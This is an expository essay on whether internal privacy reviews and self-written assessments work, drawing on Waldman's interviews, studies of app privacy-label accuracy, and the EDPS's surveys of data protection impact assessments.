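Those experiments concern individual judgement. Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and society, studied how a whole system of review can lose touch with its purpose. Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law* asked why so much inequality remained in American workplaces fifty years after the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination there. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law’s False Promise*, summarises the answer in six stages:

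1. Legislators pass a vague law. The Act doesn't define discrimination or explain how an employer should prevent it.
2. Lawyers and personnel managers interpret the law for their employers, mostly as a risk of lawsuits.
3. They set up visible structures in response, such as an anti-discrimination policy, a diversity office and a complaints procedure.
4. These structures become the place where the company applies the law day to day, with its own staff deciding what the law means.
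5. The company uses the structures to resist employees' claims, and disputes turn to whether it had a proper procedure.
6. Judges begin by mentioning the procedure, later treat it as relevant evidence, and finally accept its existence as proof that the company complied.

Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations a law is supposed to govern end up shaping its meaning. Such structures can do good where a company takes them seriously, but a company can also have a policy it never enforces, or a complaints board that rejects every claim. If fair and unfair employers all have the same policy, a judge who checks only whether a policy exists can't tell them apart, even if every document is genuine.

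Ari Waldman, a legal scholar and sociologist, argues that much the same is happening to privacy law. His evidence in *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) came from interviews in 2016 and 2017 with nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers, and with 14 lawyers at private firms. The article draws mainly on the technologists who had worked at high-tech companies.

Many interviewees understood privacy as telling users what happens to their data, or as encryption. Eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined, one of them in a five-minute talk. Several had never met a privacy specialist at work. At Google, designs had to pass a privacy team before release, and one former employee remembered a manager summarizing the outcome: "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". The same person said of the team, "They didn't stop us from doing our work." These interviewees described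 a team that mostly asked whether anyone could hack the product, not one that improved designs early on, which can be useful even if the team never stops anyone.

Compliance staff described the paperwork as a way to protect the company. Waldman asked 13 of them about a New York executive's remark that "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us", and 11 agreed. A good record can also help a regulator, but someone writing a file for the company's defence has little reason to include the most worrying facts.

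Bringing in an outside reviewer doesn't necessarily help, because the reviewer may still rely on the company's own account. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Google to have an independent assessor examine its privacy programme every two years. Waldman read a redacted copy of the first report and found that the report supported its main conclusions by citing Google's own statements and its answers to the assessor's questions.

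Waldman later wrote a book on the subject, *Industry Unbound*, based on 125 interviews over four years. Paul Ohm, who reviewed it for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, highlights what Waldman calls the "access trap". Privacy staff come to believe that they must be selective about their objections, because teams will stop inviting them to decision-making meetings if they object to everything. A well-meaning reviewer could plausibly drift towards approval this way without ever deciding to be lenient.

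These interviews have clear limits. Waldman found about a third of the people in the 2018 study through earlier interviewees, who tend to recommend people like themselves, and warns that the sample doesn't represent technologists in general. Nearly all the interviewees chose to be at least partly anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check their accounts. The interviews were also done before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, and companies have since developed more specialised privacy roles. Samarin, Narla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 American privacy engineers and found that their responsibilities and place in the organisation still varied widely.

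Waldman asked people what reviews were like but didn't count the unsafe launches that reviewers stopped. An engineer who never met a privacy specialist may have worked on a product whose risks a specialist had already dealt with.

### The case that reviews do change products

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two scholars at Berkeley, had reached a more hopeful view in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*. They started from the point that nobody since 1994 had studied in depth how companies manage privacy. They interviewed chief privacy officers whose peers had named them as leaders in the field. According to Waldman's summary, these officers treated the law as a minimum and called themselves "stewards" of people's data. The most successful ones reported to the board and had privacy specialists inside the business units, who could raise a problem while a product was still being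 designed.

Bamberger and Mulligan also disagree with Edelman about vague laws. Edelman argues that vagueness lets a company settle for symbolic compliance. They found that it also gave good privacy officers room to go beyond the rules, while the FTC's enforcement and public anger over data breaches gave employers a reason to listen to them. Their later fieldwork in five countries supports this to some extent. According to the publisher's summary of their book *Privacy on the Ground*, companies in countries with more detailed rules, such as France and Spain, leaned towards compliance processes and did less to build privacy into their everyday work.

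The two sets of interviews can be reconciled, because a privacy officer may accurately describe an ambitious programme that an engineer four levels down has never heard of. But the privacy officers were leaders in their profession describing their own work. Waldman's engineers had less reason to flatter the programme, so they are probably better witnesses to whether it affected the product. Some of them still thought a proper process would have been worth having. One, who had worked at a large sharing-economy company without seeing a privacy checklist, said that such a policy "really could have helped us avoid some problems".

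American government agencies offer a rough comparison, because a 2002 law requires all of them to write privacy impact assessments for new technology that handles personal data. At the Department of Homeland Security, the privacy office had its own lawyers. One of them, Kenneth Mortensen, told RFID Journal that "we have privacy baked in" (*Agencies Affirm Privacy Policies for RFID*). The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told the US Senate that these assessments were valuable "when treated seriously" (CDT, 2008). It said that Homeland Security's were 25 to 35 pages long, while most of the State Department's were one or two. The group had written to the Secretary of State the year before to complain about the assessment for electronic passports, and never received a reply.

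In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan likewise found that agencies differed widely in how well they followed the law. The same legal duty can therefore produce serious work in one organisation and a formality in another. An assessment's length is only a rough guide to how serious the work was. A one-page assessment of a complicated passport system can hardly be thorough, but a team can fill thirty pages without mentioning the main risk.

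### Signs a company can measure

A company can test whether its approvals are rubber stamps by planting known faults in some of the launches it sends for review, without telling the reviewers which ones, and counting how many faults the reviewers find. If they find 16 out of 20, the best estimate is that they catch 80% of such faults, though with so few trials the true figure could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. To calculate discriminating power, the company also needs to know how often the reviewers stop safe launches, which it could measure by mixing in old products that have run for years without trouble.

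Planted faults would distinguish a reviewer whose team is very careful from one who signs without reading. But they test only for problems that somebody has thought of. The chatbot team would never have planted a fault that affected applicants with weak English, so somebody outside the team should choose the faults. The faults should go into the product as well as the form, since a reviewer may be good at spotting a worrying sentence but not know how to test a chatbot. Checking a random sample of launches after release can reveal some of the faults that nobody thought to plant.

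Time per review is easier to measure but less informative. A committee member with 200 launches a quarter and four hours a week to read them has about 16 minutes for each, which may be enough for a new font but not for a hiring tool. If complicated launches take no longer to review than simple ones, the reviewer probably isn't looking closely at either. Long review times are weak evidence of careful reading, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

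Changes made after review can be misleading evidence of independence, as the second valuation experiment shows. Some agents in it hoped that their clients would reward them with future business. Only 17% of these agents endorsed the client's valuation without comment, compared with about half of the other agents. But two-thirds of the revisions they suggested urged the client to take a more extreme position, and only 27% urged moderation. A company should therefore count only the changes that make a product safer for users, and check that those changes reached the released version. Even then, a low count may just mean that the team did its work well before the review.

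The last sign is agreement with a blind second reviewer, who assesses the same launch without knowing the first verdict. The overall agreement rate is misleading for the same reason as the approval rate. Two people who each approve 94% of launches at random will agree 89% of the time. Two reviewers as good as review A, making their mistakes independently, would agree only slightly more often, 95% of the time.

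Looking only at the launches that the first reviewer stopped is more revealing. The second would also stop about 55% of them if both reviewers were as good as review A, but only 6% if both were as poor as review B. But agreement shows only that the reviewers are consistent, and they may both miss the same problems. If both report to the head of product who wants the chatbot out by autumn, they may agree because they share a bias, as the buyers' agents did when they undervalued the company.

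## How accurately developers report on their own products

Two careful reviewers can also agree and both be wrong if they read the same inaccurate description. The team usually writes that description, so it matters how often teams describe their own products incorrectly. Companies rarely publish their internal launch files, but the two big app stores publish something similar for more than a million apps.

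European law already expects organisations to know what data their products use. Article 25 of the GDPR, often called privacy by design, applies to any organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The organisation must build in data protection from the planning stage onwards, and its default settings must limit processing to the data needed for each purpose. It has to judge which measures are appropriate given the risks, the cost and the available technology. A torch app that sends its users' location to advertisers by default would be hard to defend under this rule. But developers can only leave out data collection they know about, and much of it happens in code they didn't write.

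### Privacy labels and what to compare them with

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect. Google has done the same since July 2022. Each store shows the answers to users as a short privacy label, which Google calls the Data Safety section. The answers must cover the developer's own code and any third-party libraries, which are ready-made software that shows adverts, counts users or reports crashes. Apple doesn't verify the answers. Google detects some omissions but holds the developer responsible for the label's accuracy.

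Researchers have checked these labels in four ways:

| Compared with | What a mismatch can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The app's privacy policy | The developer has given two different accounts | Which account is right, and whether the policy describes another product |
| The same app's label in the other store | The developer has given two different accounts | Which account is right, and whether the two versions of the app differ |
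| The app's code | The app could obtain undeclared data | Whether that code ever runs or sends the data anywhere |
| The app while it runs | The app obtained or sent undeclared data during the test | What the recipient did with the data |

### Labels against policies

*Honesty is the Best Policy*, by Ali, Balash and colleagues (2023), is one of the largest comparisons of the privacy labels that developers fill in for Apple apps with the apps' privacy policies. The team trained language models on policies annotated by law students, then used the models to find statements about data collection in the policies of 474,669 apps. The developers of 190,965 apps declared on the label that they collected data linked to users' identities. Another 228,539 apps had policies that described such collection but labels that didn't.

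Ali and colleagues report that, of the 172,924 apps whose developers had declared that they collected no data, 97% had policies indicating otherwise. That figure appears to include every app for which the models found no statement that it collects nothing, but a policy can omit that statement without describing any collection. The models found descriptions of data linked to users in the policies of 131,310 of these apps, so 76% is a safer figure.

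A privacy policy is also a self-report, so even the 76% figure isn't the share of false labels. Lawyers often write policies broadly, to cover anything the company might do. *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Google's Clock app. Google declares no location data on the app's label, but its single policy for all its products mentions location because of Google Maps. The opposite mismatch is more informative, because if a developer declares some collection on the label and leaves it out of the policy, at least one of the two must be wrong.

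Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2026), in *PrivPRISM*, examined how much of the gap between labels and policies comes from shared policies. They used language models to compare labels and policies for 7,770 popular games on Google Play and 1,711 other apps, and found discrepancies in about 53% of cases for games and 61% for the other apps. These percentages seem to be based on 3,400 and 1,254 comparisons, in which the researchers matched each distinct policy with the most downloaded app that used it. On average, a game's label included only 24% of the types of data that the developer collected according to its policy. Combining the labels of all games that shared a policy raised this by about nine percentage points, so shared policies explain some, but not most, of the gap.

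Some privacy policies were too poor to use as a benchmark. One game with more than 100 million downloads linked to a policy that named a different developer. The games company Berni Mobile said in a policy of about 100 words that it collected no personal user data, but declared on the label of its Italian crossword game that it collected approximate location and device identifiers.

### Where the 60% and 81% figures come from

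Later papers, including *PrivPRISM*, often repeat the figure that 60% of apps have different privacy labels in the Android and iOS stores. It comes from *Comparing Privacy Labels of Applications in Android and iOS* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, November 2023), which identified 165,000 apps available in both stores. About 100,000 of them had a label in each store, and for at least 60% of those apps the two labels differed somewhere. The paper's introduction gives the share as 51.5%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

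The 60% includes any mismatch in the type of data or the purpose. For example, Twitch's developers declared on Google Play that they used purchase history to make the app work, and on the App Store that they used it for analytics and personalisation. Only 22% of the pairs differed on the simpler question of whether the app collects any data. One of these was KineMaster, a video editor with more than 400 million downloads, whose developer told Google that the app collected no data but told Apple that it collected location and identifiers.

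Two different labels for the same app can also both be correct. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (Lin, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how Apple's and Google's stores define terms differently and exempt different practices. Google, for example, doesn't require developers to declare data that they process only "ephemerally" or send with end-to-end encryption. The Android and Apple versions of an app may also contain different libraries.

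For *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (2024), Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues selected nearly 5,000 popular free Android apps. They used software to operate each app on a phone for five minutes while recording which data it accessed and what it sent over the network. In March, June and September 2023, about 81% of the apps they could still test had at least one data practice that the developer had not declared.

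This is much better evidence than a comparison of two documents, but the 81% counts any app that accessed undeclared data, even if it never sent the data anywhere. Google asks developers to declare only data that leaves the phone, a rule Arkalakis and colleagues thought too lax. About 43% of apps sent undeclared data over the network during the tests. The true share may be higher, because the researchers couldn't recognise data that an app had encrypted or disguised before sending it. But some of the transfers they detected may have been within Google's rules, which exempt data sent to a developer's service providers, for instance.

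The results of tests on Apple apps depend just as heavily on definitions. Lin and colleagues cite one test that found undeclared transmissions in 16% of 1,687 apps. They cite another that also counted undeclared purposes and found inaccurate labels for 67% of 5,102 apps.

Two studies of app code also suggest that omissions are common. Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, examined the 15,000 most popular apps whose developers declared in Google's privacy labels that they shared no data, and found an advertising or analytics library in 42% of them. Silva and colleagues searched the code of several thousand games for places where it could obtain sensitive data such as location or financial details. The games' privacy policies covered 66.8% of these places and their labels only 36.4%, though some of that code may never run.

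A large share of Android labels probably leave something out. None of these percentages directly measures the error rate, but the network tests and the library check have different weaknesses and both give figures above 40%.

### Misunderstanding or self-interest

A developer might leave data off an app's privacy label because they don't know the app collects it, or because they want to hide that from users. If self-interest explained all the errors, nearly all of them would make apps look better than they are, whereas confused developers would also make errors that make their apps look worse.

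Developers make many mistakes, both under-reporting and over-reporting the data their apps collect. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) compares the labels of 20 apps with their code, screens and permissions, and discusses Signal as a case of under-reporting and Instagram as one of over-reporting. In the year-long study of Google's labels, the developers of about 45,000 apps changed their declaration from collecting no data to collecting some, and the developers of about 44,000 made the opposite change. Among apps whose Google and Apple labels disagreed about whether they collected any data, developers declared collection only to Google for 42% and only to Apple for 58%. These disagreements look more like mistakes than concealment, because a developer trying to hide data collection would presumably hide it in both stores.

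Developers' own explanations also suggest confusion. Khandelwal's team emailed 30,000 Android developers whose labels looked odd or had changed, and received 889 usable replies. The earlier of their two papers on these replies covers 165 developers who had declared that they collected and shared no data, but also that they encrypted data in transit. Of these, 56% said that outside services such as advertising networks collected data, but weren't sure whether that belonged on the form. Another 36% didn't know what data was collected. They may have declared encryption because it seemed the right answer to a question about privacy, as it did to many of the engineers Waldman interviewed. Of 130 developers who had switched from declaring no collection to declaring some, 74% had since realised that their libraries collected data.

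Others struggled with the form itself. One company blamed an administrator who wasn't a native English speaker and misunderstood "ephemerally". Another developer complained that Google's policies "are difficult to understand and they shift like sand". Lin and colleagues summarise interviews with 12 Apple developers, which found that developers underestimated what libraries collected, forgot about data their apps gathered, and misunderstood what Apple meant by data "linked" to a user.

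These replies probably make developers look more innocent than they are. Only about 3% of those contacted sent a usable answer, and a developer who had knowingly hidden something had little reason to reply and admit it. Evidence from apps' behaviour is less prone to this bias, and it is less favourable to developers. Arkalakis and colleagues traced 59% of the undeclared access they found to third-party libraries, but 41% to the app's own code, which its developers should know much better. They say they can neither establish nor rule out malicious intent.

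Companies also have a motive to disclose more in their policies than on their labels. Ali and colleagues point out that a company can get into legal trouble if its policy leaves something out, whereas declaring sensitive data on a label can put people off downloading the app. That would explain why policies describe so much more collection than labels do, but there is a more innocent explanation. About 65% of the apps had policies that resembled standard templates, and a developer who copies a template may describe collection that never happens.

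Developers also sometimes over-report deliberately. Some told Khandelwal's team that Google checked for undeclared data collection but not for false declarations, and one concluded that "it is safe to declare all possible data collected". Another said they had declared data their app didn't collect, because Google wouldn't publish the app otherwise. These developers understood their apps well enough, but they cared more about passing the review than about accuracy.

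A developer can be both confused and biased. If it isn't clear whether "collecting" data includes what an advertising library does, a developer may sincerely believe the convenient answer, that it doesn't. The auditors who were more lenient when they worked for the company had similar room for interpretation, because accounting rules didn't settle their cases.

### Why the remedies differ

Suppose two developers both fail to declare that an advertising library collects location data. One doesn't know that it does, and the other is worried about losing downloads. A clear list of what the library collects would let the first developer make an accurate declaration, but the second would only learn what to conceal. The second is more likely to change if the store tests apps and removes those with false declarations. If the store relies on penalties alone, the first developer may declare every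 type of data to avoid a penalty, and users can no longer tell which apps actually collect their location.

Khandelwal and colleagues mostly recommend ways to reduce confusion, such as simpler forms, guidance in more languages, clear reasons for rejections and better information about libraries. Google already publishes an index of libraries, but it lists the permissions they request, not the kinds of data they collect. Arkalakis and colleagues place more emphasis on enforcement and want the stores to test apps regularly, publish the results and penalise violations.

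Automated testing could help with both problems if developers can use it before they submit the form. It would show honest developers what the libraries send, and dishonest ones that the store can detect false answers. Google sells such a service, called Checks, but small developers may not be able to afford it. The test also has to detect over-reporting, or developers will keep declaring everything.

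### How far the comparison carries over to launch reviews

App labels are an imperfect guide to how a company's own teams would describe their launches, because many apps come from small developers with no lawyer or privacy specialist. A product team at a large company can usually ask someone for help. One developer who replied to the survey had built an app with an online app-making service and couldn't find out what code the app contained.

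That doesn't guarantee an accurate label, though. Arkalakis and colleagues tested 99 of Google's own apps in July 2023 and found discrepancies in 47. They couldn't trace any of the discrepancies to third-party code. This count again includes access to data that may never have left the phone, but 24 of the apps shared device identifiers or similar data that Google hadn't declared. If Google can't reliably fill in its own form, developers' inexperience only partly explains the errors.

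Most labels also receive little scrutiny, whereas a launch reviewer can question the team about a vague answer. Developers who expect questions may take more care. But the reviewer has to check whether the answers are accurate. In September 2023, 27 of the Android apps in the study carried a badge for an independent security review, and nine still had discrepancies. Google warns that such a review may not verify the label.

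A label also describes an app without deciding whether it may launch. The label's accuracy doesn't establish whether the app is safe, so these studies can't show how many unsafe products a team would approve. They test only whether developers can state which data their product handles and why, which is easier than predicting whom it might hurt. A team that overlooks the data a library sends could make the same mistake on an internal form, and the mistake would matter more if software used the answers to decide whether anyone needed to review the launch.

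## How good self-written data protection impact assessments are

A developer filling in a privacy label only has to state what data the app collects, but whoever writes a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) also has to judge how the product could harm people and what to do about it. European law has required these assessments for risky uses of personal data since 2018. Organisations rarely publish them, but one regulator has collected dozens and checked what they contain.

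### What the GDPR requires

Articles 35 and 36 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) set the rules for data protection impact assessments. They apply to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data.

The controller starts with screening. If the processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, the controller must write a DPIA before the processing begins. Article 35 names three such cases:

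- extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health data, or of criminal records
- large-scale monitoring of public places

National data protection authorities must publish lists of the kinds of processing that need a DPIA, and may also list kinds that don't. In all other cases, the controller has to decide for itself whether the risk is high.

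If the job site had to write a DPIA for its chatbot, the document would need at least four parts:

1. **Description.** What the chatbot does with applicants' data, and why.
2. **Necessity and proportionality.** Whether employers really need the summaries, and whether the benefit justifies the effect on applicants.
3. **Risks to people's rights and freedoms.** For example, the chatbot might put applicants with weak English at a disadvantage.
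4. **Safeguards.** What the site will do about those risks.

If the controller has a data protection officer (DPO), it must ask the DPO for advice. The DPO is a specialist who advises the controller on data protection law and monitors its compliance, but the controller makes the decisions. "Where appropriate", the controller must also ask the people affected, or their representatives, for their views. If the risk changes later, the controller must check whether the processing still matches the assessment.

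Article 36 covers the only point at which the controller must involve an outsider. The controller must consult the data protection authority before processing starts if the DPIA indicates that the risk would be high without safeguards. This is usually read to mean that the controller has to consult only if the risk would remain high even with the safeguards it can find. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) follows this reading. Read literally, the rule could cover almost every DPIA, because controllers mostly write them for processing they already think is risky.

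The authority then has up to eight weeks to respond. It can take six more weeks if the case is complicated, and can pause the deadline while it waits for information. If it thinks the processing would break the law, it must give written advice and may use its other powers, which include banning the processing.

A data protection impact assessment is a self-assessment, and the GDPR doesn't specify who inside the organisation must write it or approve the launch. Whether the regulator reviews the launch in advance also depends on the controller's own rating of the residual risk.

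### The incentive to rate the remaining risk as acceptable

A controller that records a high residual risk may have to wait 14 weeks or longer, and the regulator may then stop the launch. If it records the same risk as medium, it can start the next day. Failing to consult the regulator when the law requires it is a breach, but the regulator would have to find out about the processing and disagree with the rating before it could act.

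A team can easily change a rating without lying. Many organisations score a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity. Suppose the job site rates both from 1 to 4 and treats a score of 8 or more as high. The team gives unfair summaries a severity of 3. If it also rates their likelihood as 3, the score is 9 and the site must consult the authority. If it rates their likelihood as 2, the score is 6 and the chatbot can go live in time for the autumn. The team has tested the chatbot only in fluent English, so it has hardly any evidence for either number. The privacy professionals in Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten's *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment* (2023) also said that likelihood is harder to judge than severity.

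Some evidence that this incentive affects ratings comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions and agencies handle personal data. These bodies follow a separate regulation with nearly the same rules on DPIAs. One DPO who replied to the EDPS's *Survey on Data Protection Impact Assessments under Article 39 of the Regulation* (2020) had noticed that people either "toned down" the risks or chose safeguards for the institution's convenience, and that they didn't document those decisions.

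Four years later, several EU bodies told the EDPS that they had never consulted it because their safeguards had always reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The EDPS had not expected many consultations, but it had expected "definitely more than the ones received", according to *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024*, a set of slides by the head of its consultation and audit team (García Sánchez, 2024).

The lack of consultations doesn't prove that anyone distorted the ratings. The safeguards may have worked, and some bodies may have dropped projects they couldn't make safe. Some bodies asked the EDPS for informal advice, and two relied on assessments by other EU bodies. Careful and careless organisations can both produce a low consultation rate, just as they can both produce a high approval rate, so someone has to read the assessments to tell them apart.

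### What the EDPS found in 79 assessments

In 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) sent a questionnaire to 72 EU bodies. It asked most of them for the last two data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) they had decided not to submit for consultation, and asked the European Commission, the European Parliament and the Council's secretariat for their last ten. The EDPS could have received up to 168 DPIAs but received 79, partly because 31 bodies had never written one or had none that fitted the request.

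| What the EDPS found | Number of the 79 DPIAs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fell short on assessing the risks to people's rights and freedoms | 37 | 47% |
| Lacked the minimum content on necessity and proportionality | 15 | 19% |
| Documented some input from the DPO | 45 | 57% |
| Documented the DPO's advice on whether to consult the EDPS | 26 | 33% |
| Documented consulting representatives of the people affected | 3 | 4% |

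The first figure is the most serious, because assessing the risks to people is the main purpose of a DPIA. Some of the 37 did assess risks, but not the risks to people's rights. García Sánchez thinks the people who wrote these assessments relied too much on information security, which protects data from hackers, accidents and loss. But a system can harm people while working as planned. Even if the job site protected its applicants' data perfectly, the chatbot would still write thin summaries for those with weak English. Many of the engineers Waldman interviewed had a similarly narrow idea of privacy.

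Many assessments also used numerical scores without explaining how the author chose them, so a reader couldn't tell whether a likelihood of 2 should have been a 3. Some authors identified a risk during screening but left it out of the DPIA, or listed a risk in the DPIA but didn't assess it. One author referred to "possible measures" without naming any.

The 15 assessments with too little on necessity and proportionality came from nine bodies. Most often, the author had considered whether the processing was necessary but not whether it was proportionate. It is easy to show that a summary of each applicant helps employers choose, but harder to show that the benefit justifies the effect on the applicants.

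Only a third of the assessments documented any advice from the data protection officer (DPO) on consultation, although the European Data Protection Supervisor had asked the bodies to refer to the DPO's advice when they sent their assessments. Some DPOs may have given advice that nobody wrote down, so the figures on DPOs reflect record-keeping as well as involvement. In some cases the controller had ignored or overruled the DPO.

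Three of the 79 assessments mentioned consulting the people affected. The omission doesn't by itself make the other 76 unlawful, because the duty to consult applies only where consultation is appropriate, but it was a missed opportunity. For example, a few applicants with weak English might have pointed out the chatbot's fault in an afternoon.

### How the results compare with 2020

In the 2020 survey, 40 bodies replied and the EDPS received 17 finished DPIAs, which ranged from five to 55 pages. By 2024, the bodies had carried out 242 since 2018. The growth is real but smaller than García Sánchez's comparison of the two figures suggests, because the 17 were only the DPIAs the EDPS had received, and it had asked each body for no more than two. In 2024, 41 bodies had still written one DPIA or none.

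The EDPS described much the same problem in 2020, but it didn't count faults, so we can't tell whether the assessments have improved. Several bodies had assessed security cameras on buildings along the routes of political demonstrations. Almost none mentioned that the cameras might discourage people from demonstrating, even though the EDPS's guidance used this example. Some listed the demonstrators as a possible security risk. One data protection officer told the EDPS that colleagues saw data processing as "something ethereal that has no direct impact" on people's lives.

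Some bodies replied in 2020 that writing an assessment had helped them think through the processing in detail and improve it. Others had trouble persuading colleagues that it was worth the time. One data protection officer wrote that controllers saw no benefit in the assessments and did them only when the officer insisted.

### How far the EDPS's figures can be trusted

García Sánchez called the 2024 conclusions preliminary. The EDPS completed its work on DPIAs in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and has since published the final report, *Report on DPIA survey 2024 to EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies*. It covers only administrative data and excludes the police and criminal justice work of agencies such as Europol.

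Staff at public bodies wrote all of these assessments. Companies have more to gain from an early launch, which could make their assessments worse, but the largest ones also have more privacy staff than a small EU agency. Some of the data protection officers who replied in 2020 did the job part-time.

The EDPS also asked only for DPIAs whose authors had decided not to consult it. Authors who admit to a high residual risk, and therefore consult the EDPS, have probably thought harder about what could go wrong, so leaving them out may make DPIAs in general look worse than they are. But the sample is useful for studying how organisations judge their own launches, because the regulator hadn't reviewed the processing before it started.

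The EDPS checked the assessments, not the systems they described. An assessment's quality doesn't establish whether a project is safe, since a harmless staff survey may be poorly assessed and a thorough assessment may describe something that should never go ahead. The figures don't show how many unsafe projects the DPIAs stopped, so nobody can use them to calculate how well DPIAs distinguish unsafe projects from safe ones.

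### What researchers have found

Academic research does little to fill that gap. Iwaya and colleagues searched four databases in November 2023 for studies of privacy impact assessments in practice. These assessments are older than the GDPR, and the DPIA is Europe's legally required version. From 746 results, they kept 45 publications, including opinion papers and accounts of personal experience. Only four were quantitative studies, and many of the 28 qualitative studies had weak methods. They concluded that there is still too little evidence on whether the assessments work.

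One reason it is hard to judge the quality of self-written data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) is that outsiders can seldom read them. In *Privacy impact assessment reports*, Wadhwa (2012) reviewed published reports from five countries and called for a central collection. Wadhwa believed the paper was the first to examine the reports themselves. In 2024, only eight EU bodies told the European Data Protection Supervisor that they had a policy of publishing DPIAs. One reason bodies gave in 2020 for keeping them private was that a DPIA might reveal security weaknesses in a system. That is a fair concern, but an organisation could remove those passages and publish the rest. Published reports may also be better than average, since an organisation has little reason to release its worst.

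Most researchers have therefore talked to the people who write or advise on the assessments. Zarrabi and colleagues held focus groups with 16 privacy professionals in January 2018, four months before the GDPR took effect, and repeated them in November 2019 with a partly different group. Awareness of data protection had improved by then, but the participants found templates useful mainly for showing compliance and less for thinking about how to protect people. They also pointed out that privacy specialists usually have no training in risk assessment. The groups were small, but a separate Dutch study, which Zarrabi and colleagues cite, reached a similar result to the EDPS. It used interviews with DPOs and concluded that DPIAs focused on effects on the business instead of people's rights.

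*Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey with 29 usable responses from people who had taken part in DPIAs, mostly at large organisations. Only one respondent rated their organisation's DPIAs as poor, and 17 rated them as good or very good. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the EDPS's finding that nearly half of the assessments it read fell short on the central question. The two groups of organisations differ, so the DPIAs in the survey may have been better. But DPOs were the largest group of respondents, and they were judging a process for which they were partly responsible.

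The survey is more useful on working conditions, because respondents had less reason to make these sound better than they were. 79% chose the complexity of the processing as one of their biggest challenges, and 59% chose a lack of time. Teams often had two to four members. Only 17% of respondents said representatives of the people affected took part. Only 59% said their organisation reviewed a DPIA when the process changed, and 7% said it never reviewed them. Hansen and colleagues recruited partly through professional networks, so the respondents probably care more about DPIAs than most people who have to write them.

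Hansen and colleagues also summarise earlier case studies that tested DPIAs in twelve small and medium-sized companies. The assessments showed promise in supporting managers and developers, but they took a lot of work, and team members from different professions had trouble understanding one another. The assessments could also conflict with the company's commercial interests.

### What the better assessments had in common

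In both surveys, the EDPS found that people writing assessments did best with checklists that contained full written instructions, examples and counterexamples, rather than with spreadsheets. The forms worked particularly well if the writer had to give a reason for each box they ticked.

In 2020 one body filled in a screening form for its plan to track staff health during the COVID-19 pandemic. It ticked the box for sensitive data, but answered "no" to the questions about vulnerable people and about automatic decisions with serious effects. The plan covered the symptoms of people who lived with staff members, which could include children, and an employee with symptoms might automatically lose access to the office. The EDPS accepted that the body may have been right not to write a full DPIA, but the form didn't require reasons, so nobody could check whether it was. Another body submitted a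 screening form with "no" ticked in every box and nothing else written.

A better form asked the author to describe how a criterion applied when the answer was "yes", and to explain a "no" in borderline cases. These explanations make answers easier to challenge. If the job site's team only ticks "no" beside "Could this lead to discrimination?", a committee member has nothing to question. If the team adds "because every applicant gets the same questions", the committee member may notice that this reason ignores the summaries. The team might also notice this while writing the explanation.

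Having to give reasons helps most with carelessness and wishful ratings. It helps much less with faults nobody on the team knows about, and a practised writer can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer. The surveys don't prove that the forms caused the better work, because organisations that take DPIAs seriously may also design better forms. García Sánchez notes that good templates don't guarantee good DPIAs, but that bad ones always lead to bad DPIAs. Some of the templates had little room for risks other than information security, and others had no place to carry over the screening results.

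Several of the good examples drew the author's attention to the people affected. One form included a question about whether the processing might make people less likely to exercise their rights, such as the right to speak freely. In an assessment of a network that used health data in its communications, the author considered how publicity about a rare disease might harm a patient's career. Another form included questions about what concerns the data protection officer had raised and how the author had dealt with them.

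Hiring consultants to write the assessment was not a reliable solution. One body complained in 2020 that IT security firms saw DPIAs as a new line of business but lacked the necessary knowledge of data protection. Another found that its own staff still had to guide the consultants closely. None of the best practices the EDPS identified in 2024 came from outsourced assessments. This fits the argument that the people who run a system know it best.

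Bodies advised involving the data protection officer early, while the design could still change. One warned that an early assessment may no longer match the finished product, because developers add and remove features. Somebody should compare the assessment with the product before launch.

### What the 2026 template changes

In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted a draft template for data protection impact assessments and invited comments until 9 June. According to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency*, national authorities will then take steps to adopt the template as their only form or as a model for their own forms. Controllers may still assess risks using any method they prefer and record the results in the template.

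The template addresses several of the weaknesses that the EDPS found. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) divides the risks into two sections. The first covers harms that could occur "even if everything works exactly as designed", and the second covers harms from errors, accidents and attacks. An author who thinks only about hackers would have to leave the first section empty or realise that something was missing.

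The author also has to explain what each score means and which level of risk the organisation accepts. According to the explainer, a risk may be unacceptable because the harm would be very severe, however unlikely. Under that rule, a team couldn't always make a serious risk acceptable by lowering its likelihood score from 3 to 2.

For each safeguard, the author must record whether it is planned, partly in place or fully working. Marking a safeguard as "fully working" requires evidence that it works in the live system, which should make it harder to lower a risk score by citing a filter that hasn't been built. The author must also state how the controller acted on the DPO's advice and, if the people affected didn't take part, explain why.

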